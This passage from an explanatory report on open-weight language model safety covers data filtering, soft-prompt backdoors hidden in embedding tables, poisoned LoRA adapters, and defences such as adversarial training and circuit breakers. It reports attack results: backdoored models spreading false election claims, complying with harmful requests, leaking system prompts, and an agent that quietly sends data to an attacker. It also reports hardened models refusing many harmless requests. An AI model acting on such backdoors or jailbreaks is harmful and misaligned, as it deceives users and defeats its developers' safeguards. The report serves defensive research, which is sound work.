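O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on either ordinary or filtered data. The strict filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version, used only in the final stage, passed such documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

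The team also made it harder to score well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the material. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version, they hid the options from the model and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with learned changes to their internal values at several layers, a method closely related to a soft prompt. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the prompt left out the options. The team suspects that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. This fits the idea that such attacks can only bring out what is already in the weights, and it gives another reason for caution about the embedding results of Che and colleagues.

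The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, which isn't much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who could run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect the training material to be the bigger obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might take more expertise to assemble.

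The researchers also added false information about biology to the training data, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making them more familiar with the vocabulary.

### Does missing knowledge make a model hard to teach?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering explains this resistance. They argue that the information in a model doesn't determine how quickly it can learn. Two models can contain the same information and give identical answers but respond very differently to training.

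If a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b, it outputs 1 when both weights are 1 and also when a is 10 and b is 0.1. Nobody could tell these two versions apart by using them. But one small step of gradient descent changes the output by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the second learns about 50 times as fast at first.

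Attention in a language model uses pairs of matrices that are multiplied together, so someone with the weights can scale one up and the other down without changing the model's answers. Rosati and colleagues did this to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned them briefly on part of WMDP-Bio, and measured their accuracy on that part and on held-out questions.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) |
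|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model still contained everything it had learned. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to help a model resist tampering.

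Their results don't fully support that conclusion. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. Each model was run three times and the results varied a lot between runs, so it's uncertain whether a gap remains. An attacker could presumably rescale the unfiltered model to learn faster as well, which might widen the gap again. The fine-tuning lasted 293 steps, so the results are also weak evidence about what happens over 10,000.

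The theoretical argument is stronger. Rosati and colleagues build a tiny model that contains no information about the right answers yet learns them perfectly in one step. So a developer can't prove that a model will be slow to learn a subject just by showing that the knowledge is missing. They add that filtering can still be useful and that their proofs concern training, not what a model can reveal when someone uses it.

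A soft prompt trained on openings without answers gives the model no new facts, unlike fine-tuning on biology questions. If filtering has kept a fact out of the model, and the model can't infer it from what it did learn, the soft prompt can't recover it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model solved 81.0% of the problems in a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures.

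The share of problems that the model couldn't solve therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved four out of five. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33%. Even after filtering, the new model is much better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless.

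The effect may be small partly because Moonshot filtered late. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a stage after the main training on text, and from its reinforcement learning tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the model has the same base as Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever that base had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training.

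Knowledge of hacking may also be harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the data. Finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding programs, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, under a licence that allows users to modify and fine-tune the model. Anyone with enough hardware can now try to train the missing skills back into it. The two published scores don't show how much work that would take.

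### What filtering cannot stop

An attacker who can put a fact in the prompt doesn't need the model to have learned it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a research paper, and asked them with and without the summary. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well even though they had never learned the subject. A model that can search the web could find such passages by itself.

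Circuit breaking helped here because it stopped filtered models from using the biology information they were given. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries.

Filtering also seems much less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at keeping out knowledge. Models trained without toxic text could still produce insults or agree to harmful requests, and were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because insults and compliance don't require precise facts. A developer who filters out dangerous science would therefore still need refusal training for other harmful requests, and a soft prompt can attack those refusals.

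How much an attacker gains by supplying the knowledge depends on how hard that knowledge is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a web search finds the right passage, the attacker could have read it without the model.

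## Can a soft prompt be hidden in a model that others download?

Yes, an attacker can store a learned vector in a model's embedding table, under an ordinary token, and publish the altered model. The model behaves normally until that token appears in the input. The victim is a person or company that trusts the shared copy. Anyone with the official release can find the change by comparing the two embedding tables, but this is harder when the copy also differs for legitimate reasons, as many do.

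### A soft prompt stored as a token

A soft prompt normally needs software that accepts vectors. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement by training a vector in the usual way, then writing it into the embedding table as the entry for one token, the trigger. The model looks up the vector whenever the trigger appears in the text, so the attack also works in an ordinary chat program or through a text-only service. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

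In the earlier toy example, the trainer ended with the soft vector (2, 2). If an attacker stores it in place of the third token's embedding, (−1, 1), anyone who types that token will probably get an answer in French. Text that uses only the other two tokens gives exactly the same results as before.

In Llama 2 7B, the attack changes only one row of the embedding table, which is 4,096 of the model's nearly 7 billion weights. Yang, Backes and colleagues describe the weights as unchanged, although strictly speaking, the embedding table is part of them. The altered models did as well as the originals on GLUE, a set of language comprehension tests, because the altered row is used only when the trigger appears. In some models, the embedding table also serves as the output matrix W, so the altered row would slightly change how likely the model is to write the trigger.

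The attacker can choose the trigger after training and can give several tokens the same vector. The attacker can also add a new token to the tokenizer, even one that stands for a whole phrase. A rare token lets the attacker decide when the backdoor activates. A common word would activate it in many people's conversations, which would spread a false claim further but make someone more likely to notice.

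### Four uses of a hidden vector

The team tested four aims on four models, using one vector and ten training examples each time. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the attack worked.

| Aim | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with a fixed false sentence, word for word | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Answer in the style of a pirate | 97 | 95 | 99 | 93 |
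| Comply with harmful requests | 96 | 95 | 60 | 82 |
| Reveal the system prompt, word for word | 100 | 96 | 98 | 98 |

The false sentence in the first row was about an election result, and Vicuna 7B repeated it exactly in 999 of 1,000 tests. The team also tried a false health claim and a threat, on two sets of questions, and the lowest score for any combination was 907 out of 1,000. A model that gives the same reply to every question is easy to detect, so they also trained a vector to work the election claim into relevant answers. They published a convincing example but no success rate, and said some answers were less successful.

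The pirate test shows that one vector can change the style of a reply while the content still depends on the question. A GPT-3.5 model scored each reply from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. A single training example was enough for 91 successes out of 100 on Vicuna 7B. Pirate talk is harmless, but a vector might slant product advice in the same way, which users would find harder to notice.

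Results varied most for harmful requests. Vicuna 7B refused only 4 of 100, while Llama 2 refused or gave no reasonable answer to 40. The attack on Llama 2 succeeded 88 times when it used five vectors, and therefore five trigger tokens. The researchers checked only a random subset of the successes by hand, so these figures should be treated with the same caution as other success rates from that period.

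Someone who runs a model at home can train their own soft prompt to get past its refusals, so they don't need a hidden trigger. The danger is greater for a company that offers a shared model to the public, because a customer who knows the trigger can get the effect of a soft prompt through a service that accepts only text.

Such a company is also the victim of the fourth attack. A system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before a user's first message, may contain business secrets. Mistral repeated 98 of 100 short test instructions exactly. On a collection of longer prompts that people actually use, Vicuna 7B's output had an average similarity of 0.68 to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. This rose to 0.82 when the team trained the vector on 100 examples.

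All four models date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer ones. In the closest work, *TrojFM*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) also trained only the trigger's embedding, on models as large as Llama 3 70B. Their method makes a model give similar output whenever the trigger appears, but the attacker can't choose the output. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites success rates of 93.5% to 98.3% for this method on Llama 3 8B.

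Newer models are probably also vulnerable to the attack by Yang, Backes and colleagues. A vector has the same effect on a model whether it comes from the embedding table or directly from the user, so a soft prompt that works on a newer model will also work when an attacker stores it under trigger tokens.

### Why people download other people's copies

The attack depends on people downloading a model from someone other than its developer, and many do. The official chat version of Llama 2 7B had 1,412,357 downloads in March 2024, according to Yang, Backes and colleagues. A copy repackaged by a single user had 248,317, more than one for every six official downloads. There is no suggestion that this user tampered with the model.

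The repackaged copy was quantised, meaning it stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. At 4 bits per number instead of 16, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14, so it can run on much cheaper hardware. Some people also use unofficial copies to avoid waiting for the developer's approval, which Meta required for Llama 2. Others want a version fine-tuned for a particular job.

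### Poisoned prompt and adapter files

People also share small files that customise a model they already have. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT*, considered an attacker who uploads a soft prompt for a task such as detecting spam. The soft prompt does the task well, but whenever a message contains a certain word, the model gives the label that the attacker chose. The training minimises the sum of two losses:

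L(P) = L₁(P) + L₂(P)

L₁ is the loss on ordinary examples with the correct labels. L₂ is the loss on examples that contain the trigger word, with the attacker's label treated as correct. A spammer could then get any message through the filter by adding the trigger word.

The attack succeeded in over 99% of cases on all eight datasets and all three models (BERT, RoBERTa and T5). Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed about the same, but it sometimes fell because the same vectors have to serve both the attack and the real task. When T5 had to judge whether a sentence answered a question, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 81.4%. A vector stored under a trigger token avoids this problem because the model uses it only when the trigger appears.

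Those models are small and old, but Yao, Lou and Qin got similar results with soft prompts for LLaMA-7B in *PoisonPrompt* (2023), where the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on six datasets. *LMSanitator* (2023) describes the reverse risk, in which a poisoned base model can pass its backdoor on to a soft prompt that a user trains honestly.

A user with some clean examples can replace a suspicious soft prompt by training a new one. *BAPLe++* (2026) proposes a version of this method for medical models that match images with text. It trains the new prompt to produce internal values that differ from those the suspicious prompt produces, so that the new prompt is less likely to learn the same backdoor.

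Most people now share LoRA adapters instead of soft prompts. Public platforms host hundreds of thousands of these adapters, and users often do little more than a quick check before using one, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). No official body vets them. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to someone else's adapter without access to its training data.

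A backdoor can do more damage in a model that acts on a user's behalf. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends data to an attacker when the system date is in 2026, without changing its reply to the user. The date is the trigger, so nobody has to type anything unusual.

Some programs scan an adapter's numbers for backdoors without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) takes this approach, on the theory that malicious training leaves a recognisable pattern in LoRA's small matrices. But these scanners can fail on larger models or new attacks. Khilar reports that one kind perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a model with 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language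 Models* (2026) notes that another scanner, PEFTGuard, caught none of the adapters made with the 2025 attack.

### Comparing a copy with the official release

The simplest defence against a hidden vector is to subtract the official embedding table from the one in the downloaded copy. If the copy is supposed to be exact, every difference should be zero. In the toy example, the first two rows would show no difference and the third would differ by (3, 1). Llama 2's table has 32,000 rows, which a computer can compare quickly without running the suspicious model. Copying the official row back is just as easy and removes the backdoor completely.

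This comparison cannot check a token that the uploader added, even in an otherwise exact copy, because the official table has no row for it. The user should remove any such token or find out what it is for.

An exact comparison with the official release doesn't work on a quantised copy, because rounding changes nearly every number. The user can allow for small differences, since rounding changes each number only slightly and a learned vector usually moves much further. If the uploader has said which program and settings they used, it is better to quantise the official release the same way and compare the results. Some programs leave the embedding table at its original precision, so the exact comparison still works on those files.

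Fine-tuned copies are harder to check. If the uploader trained only an adapter, the embedding table should match the official one, and the user can replace the whole table to be safe. If the uploader trained all the weights, many tokens' rows will have changed for legitimate reasons. Rows for common words usually change more than those for rare words, because common words appear more often in the training text. *Fine-mixing* (2022) therefore uses a test that divides the change in each row by the logarithm of the word's frequency. According to Khilar, trigger words in BERT scored about 0.44, while ordinary words scored less than 0.1.

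An attacker who knows about the test can use a common word as the trigger or keep the vector close to its original position. As the toy example showed, a vector can work after moving only a short distance. Training could easily move other rows that far, so the altered row would not stand out.

*Fine-mixing* can also repair a model by blending its weights with the clean originals, resetting suspicious embedding rows and then training briefly on clean examples. In a BERT model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing, this cut the success rate of an embedding attack from 99.98% to 15.4%, but it also lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 82.3%, a loss many users wouldn't accept. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) also looks for suspicious rows, but Khilar points out that it needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

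Ordinary fine-tuning may not remove a hidden vector. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021), Yang, Li and colleagues hid one in BERT and then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews. The backdoor still worked more than 98% of the time. Large chat models may behave differently. When Yang, Backes and colleagues moved vectors from Vicuna 7B to Llama 7B, the model Vicuna was fine-tuned from, the pirate style appeared in only 6 of 100 replies. The vector for harmful requests still succeeded 96 times, but this Llama had no refusal training, which made the attack easier.

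### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one number in the file, the hash will almost certainly be different. A user who downloads a supposedly exact copy can compare its hash with the one the developer published, and a match rules out tampering after publication. But a quantised or fine-tuned copy never matches the official hash, even if it is safe.

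A digital signature shows who published a file. If the original developer signs its own quantised versions, users can check that those versions are genuine. A signature from an unknown uploader offers much less protection. It shows only that nobody else has changed the file since it was signed, and a malicious uploader can sign a poisoned model too.

The check also has to cover every file that comes with the model, because a hash of the weights alone would still match if an attacker changed only the other files. An attacker can add a trigger through the tokenizer, and *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that code packaged with a model can alter embeddings as the model runs.

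### Scanning without a clean original

Without the official release to compare against, a user might look for rows with unusual lengths or directions. But as with any soft prompt, an attacker can make the vector look ordinary. In 2021, Yang, Li and colleagues gave their vector the same length as the one it replaced, so a scan for unusual lengths would have missed it.

Filtering the input is also unreliable. ONION, a program that deletes words that look out of place in a sentence, removed 99% of the triggers when Yang, Backes and colleagues used a rare token, but only 3% when they used an everyday expression.

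Another option is to test the tokens themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest inserting each rare word into a few sentences and checking whether the model then gives all the sentences the same label. For a chat model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing each token with ten requests would take 320,000 replies. That is possible, but the requests have to suit the backdoor. Questions about cooking would reveal a vector that makes the model talk like a pirate, but not one that only stops refusals. If the attack needs two trigger tokens in a particular order, there are about a billion pairs to try.

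More sophisticated scanners search for triggers automatically. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

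Khilar compares a fine-tuned model's layers with those of a trusted original, using a few clean fine-tuned models to learn which changes are normal. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It failed when Khilar acted as an attacker who knew about the test and trained the model to pass it without weakening the backdoor. None of these models had altered embedding tables, so the results don't show whether the method would find a vector stored there.

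### Copyright tokens and fingerprints

Yang, Backes and colleagues also suggest two benign uses for stored vectors. The first is a copyright token that would make a model ignore a passage. The model's developer would train and publish the token, and writers would put it before and after their text. If the model found the passage in a web search, it would answer from other sources.

The team tested this with pairs of short passages. In one pair, a vehicle runs on a battery in the first passage and has solar panels in the second. When the token is placed around the first passage, the model should answer "solar panels" if asked what powers the vehicle.

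| Model | Used the permitted passage (out of 20) | Used the protected passage (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 15 | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 16 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 0 |

The idea works in principle, but 20 tests based on ten questions are too few to show how reliable it is. The token doesn't stop developers from training on the text, and it works only in models whose developers have adopted it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also delete the token from a passage before the model reads it.

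The second use is a fingerprint, which would help a developer recognise its own model. The developer trains a secret token to produce a secret reply. If another company offers a model that looks like a copy, the developer types the token and checks for the reply. Yang, Backes and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it. A company that copied the model would have no unmarked original to compare it with, but it could try to erase the fingerprint by resetting the rows of rare tokens. A fingerprint is also technically a backdoor, so a scanner might flag an honest developer's model as poisoned.

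## Can a model be trained to withstand these attacks?

Training can make a model much harder to attack with text, but none of the methods tested so far has reliably stopped people who have the weights. If a developer hardens the model against one kind of attack, someone with the weights can use a stronger version of it or switch to another. Hardened models also tend to refuse more harmless requests, and some lose much of their general ability.

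### Finding the worst small change

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks a model while it is learning and teaches it to behave well under the attack. This involves two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change to the input that does the most damage, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change. Each adjustment can make a different change the most damaging one, so the trainer solves the inner problem repeatedly.

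An early method for language models, R2D2, solved the inner problem with GCG, the slow search for harmful strings of text. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, changed the embeddings instead. Their method is called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. For a harmful request with embeddings X, it looks for

δ* = the δ that maximises p(harmful opening | X + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

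Here δ contains one vector for each token of the request, and ε limits how far each token's embedding can move. The team set ε at between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. CAT then adjusts the weights to minimise

−ln p(refusal | X + δ*) + ln p(harmful opening | X + δ*) − ln p(good answer | ordinary request)

The two terms that contain δ* make up the loss under attack. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful opening 0.6, this loss is 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the loss falls to −2.89. The last term is the utility loss, which keeps the model answering ordinary requests. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

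The harmful term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Xhonneux's team therefore added cut-offs, beyond which further progress on either part of the attack loss counts for almost nothing. They also tested a variant called CAPO, which needs no ordinary requests and discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

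Working with embeddings takes much less computing. Each attack in CAT takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT needs 299 times less computing over a whole training run. Their published totals are not entirely consistent, but every way of calculating the figure from them gives more than 100 times less.

### Does the protection extend to text?

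CAT trains a model against altered embeddings, which users of a text-only service cannot enter, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that it also helped against text attacks. They tested the hardened models with GCG and two methods that write more natural jailbreaks, AutoDAN and PAIR. PAIR uses one language model to keep rewriting a request until another answers it. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to a version of Zephyr 7B trained with R2D2, but on only 10% after CAT. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted all three attacks after CAPO.

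The attacks during training were essential. When the researchers trained Google's Gemma with the same method but left the embeddings unchanged, it became no more robust. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resisted embedding attacks and how well they resisted GCG, although the p-value implies that they calculated it from only four models.

The tests of CAT used only 40 harmful requests per model, and PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B after CAT. Models can also learn the wrong rule from the training data. The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user asked politely. Polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. It had apparently learned to refuse commands, because nearly all the harmful examples in its training were phrased as commands.

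Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) later gave CAT a much harder test in *MixAT*. They made each harmful request directly and with six text attacks, and counted it as answered if any of the seven approaches worked. They also asked the models 250 harmless questions to check for excessive refusal. The table includes latent adversarial training (LAT), which is similar to CAT but changes the values inside the model's layers instead of the embeddings.

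| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 100 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 100 | 98.8 |
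| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5 | 47.2 |

CAT often stopped individual attacks, but different attacks worked on different requests, so an attacker who tried them all still got most of the answers. MixAT did better because its training attacks start further from the original request. It rewrites the request to be more persuasive, then finds the worst small change to the rewritten version's embeddings. A variant that used rewritten requests and altered embeddings separately was weaker, at 22.5% on Zephyr.

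Training Zephyr with MixAT was also cheap, at about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and an estimated $192 for R2D2. But the hardened Llama 3 refused or failed to answer 60% of the harmless questions. The robustness figures are rough because they again rest on 40 harmful requests, each worth 2.5 percentage points.

### Later variants and a theory

LAT can give strong protection, but its results vary. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models that classify text. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B that judged film reviews, GCG succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 58% after R2D2, 8% after CAT and 2% after LAT. The team's own version of LAT used about 30% less computing on average, partly because it prepared its attacks on a copy of the model with some neurons removed. GCG succeeded against it 15% of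 the time.

Chat models have been harder to protect with LAT. When Dékány and colleagues applied it to Zephyr, the most resistant version still answered 52.5% of harmful requests under at least one attack. It also scored 22.9% on a four-option knowledge test, slightly worse than guessing.

Another approach is to concentrate on the attacks that the model handles worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose a method called WARDEN, which replaces the average with a quantity of the form

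T · ln(average of e^(L/T))

where L is the loss on each attacked example and T controls how strongly the hard ones dominate. Suppose that four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. In an ordinary average, each has a quarter of the influence on training. With T at 1, the hardest example has 95% of it, and with T at 10 it has 33%. WARDEN adjusts T during training.

Zhang and colleagues combined WARDEN with CAPO on Mistral 7B, which cut the average success rate of direct requests and three kinds of text attack from 44% to 21%. The improvement sometimes came from making the model more cautious. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the success rate after CAT from 6.25% to zero, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests, down from 100%. The team also warns that learning from the hardest known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against very different ones.

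Researchers have only begun to explain why training on altered embeddings helps against text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied simplified transformers that learn to predict numbers from examples in their input. They proved that the error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

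(1 + Mρ²/N²) · S / (s⁴ + ε⁴)

The attacker changes M of the N examples, each by no more than ρ. The training bound is ε, and s and S depend on the embedding table. If s is 1 and the table stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves this term, and raising ε from 0 to 2 divides it by 17. Training against a wider range of attacks therefore gives a better guarantee. But the maximum possible error grows without limit as ρ increases, so the theorem gives no guarantee against an attacker who can make changes of any size.

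The theory also suggests that training should avoid embedding tables that stretch some directions much more than others. Fu and Wang added a penalty for this to CAT and got mixed results. Vicuna 7B became much more useful, beating a reference model's answers 65% of the time instead of 37%, but GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the usefulness score fell from 46% to 30%, compared with 86% before any adversarial training. It is unclear how much of this the penalty caused, because the researchers also gave the attack loss less weight than in ordinary CAT, and changing the strength of the penalty made little consistent difference.

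### Why a bound in training is not a bound on the attacker

CAT prepares a model for changes no larger than ε. A person who holds the weights doesn't have to respect that limit.

In the earlier toy example, the log-odds of a French reply are x + 2y − 3, and the token at (0, 1) gives French a probability of 0.27. Suppose the developer wants to prevent French replies and trains against changes of length 0.5 to the token's vector. The worst such change raises the log-odds by about 1.1, which takes the probability to 0.53. The developer then trains the model until the log-odds are x + 2y − 6. The same change now gives French a probability of only 0.05, but an attacker who moves the vector by 3 instead of 0.5 gets a French reply 94% of the time.

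A developer could choose a larger ε, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that this makes the model less useful. If the bound is large enough, the altered embeddings of a harmful request can resemble those of a harmless one, so the model has to refuse both. The toy model is linear, so it doesn't prove that every real model must eventually fail, but it does show why robustness within the bound is weak evidence of robustness outside it.

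Soft prompts also differ from the attacks in CAT because they add new vectors, while CAT's attacks move the vectors of the request itself. CAT training may help against added vectors too, but it doesn't limit where an attacker can put them. The published tests of CAT, MixAT and the 2026 variants described here used text attacks, so the low success rates of those attacks don't show that the models resist soft prompts.

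Hardening can protect an open-weight model only if the developer does it before publishing the weights. The researchers in these studies started from models that anyone could already download, and an attacker can keep using the original versions.

### Circuit breakers

In June 2024, a defence called circuit breaking appeared to solve much of this problem. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that training against particular attacks would always leave gaps. They instead tried to disrupt the internal values that a model needs to write a harmful reply, whatever the prompt.

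The method compares the model's internal values during training, h, with those of the original model, h₀, on the same text. It minimises

c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c₂ · ‖h − h₀‖

The cosine term applies to harmful text. It is 1 when the two sets of values point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the values away from their old direction until the model can no longer continue the reply sensibly. The distance term applies to harmless text and keeps the values where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the cosine term and gradually shifts half of it to the distance term.

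Circuit breakers did very well in their first tests. On Llama 3 8B, they cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%. The success rate of supplying the beginning of a harmful reply fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, so the defence seemed to fix the weakness at the start of replies that soft prompts exploit. The model's score in a conversation test fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou, Phan and colleagues also tried an attack with learned embeddings. Circuit breakers reduced its success rate from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral 7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3.

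Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found those last two figures suspicious. Researchers in other fields had learned to expect an attack with no limit on its changes to succeed every time, so a low success rate could mean that the attack was badly set up. Schwinn and Geisler downloaded the two protected models and improved the attack without extensive tuning.

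| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers (%) | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better training rule and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with several replies for each request | 100 | 100 |

One fault in the original test made the defence look better than it was. The attacked model wrote the opening the attacker wanted, then continued with meaningless filler left over from the attack's starting point. A judge would count that as a failed attack, although the model had already stopped refusing. Using a more sensible starting point fixed the problem.

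For the last row, Schwinn and Geisler collected 20 replies to each request and counted a success if the judge found any of them harmful. The 100% doesn't mean that circuit breakers had no effect, because about half of the requests still failed when the improved test used one reply per request. They also checked the judge by hand. Of 20 replies it had marked as harmful, one was wrongly marked, though other replies to that request were real successes. Three of the 20 replies it had marked as harmless were harmful.

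Zou, Phan and colleagues originally tested their defence against ten kinds of request or attack, more than most defence papers do. But people who design a defence usually spend more effort on improving it than on breaking it, and the choice of a single attack setting can hide a weakness. Schwinn and Geisler point out that image recognition went through years of similar reversals, as researchers announced defences that others then broke.

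### Is the embedding attack too strong a test?

Zou, Phan and colleagues described attacks on embeddings as unrealistically strong when they published their results. Schwinn and Geisler agree that this is true of closed models, whose customers can send only text. A closed model that is vulnerable to embedding attacks may still be safe enough in practice. Circuit breakers could be worth adding to a closed model if they stop most text attacks without making the model much worse.

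The defence doesn't help someone deciding whether to publish weights. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 are open-weight models, so anyone who downloads the protected versions can run the embedding attack on them. The test is realistic for these models, and even somewhat lenient, since the attacker could also change the weights.

The attack is still useful to the developer of a closed model as a check on other tests. It takes little compute and should almost always succeed if refusal training is the model's only defence. If it fails, the developer should look for a fault in the attack before concluding that the model is safe. Schwinn and Geisler recommend treating such results with caution, but not automatically disbelieving them. A model could also fail to give harmful answers because it never learned the relevant facts, as with the filtered models described earlier.

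### Training against changes to the weights

Some developers have instead tried to train models to withstand tampering. The best-known method, TAR, extends adversarial training to fine-tuning attacks. At each stage of training, it makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will do less damage.

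Another method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers points opposite to the gradient for ordinary tasks. Suppose a model has two weights, with a gradient of (1, 2) for harmful answers and (−1, −2) for ordinary ones. A small step that improves the harmful answers makes the ordinary answers worse by the same amount. An attacker who kept fine-tuning would end up with a model that complied with every request but could do little.

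Hossain and colleagues included five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct in *TamperBench*. The defences were TAR, circuit breaking, an extension of circuit breaking called CRL, LAT, and ReFAT, which simulates refusal ablation during training. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness under the worst attack reached 0.88 for the unprotected model and 0.87 for the CRL version. But CRL reduced the accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless text from 0.35 to 0.26.

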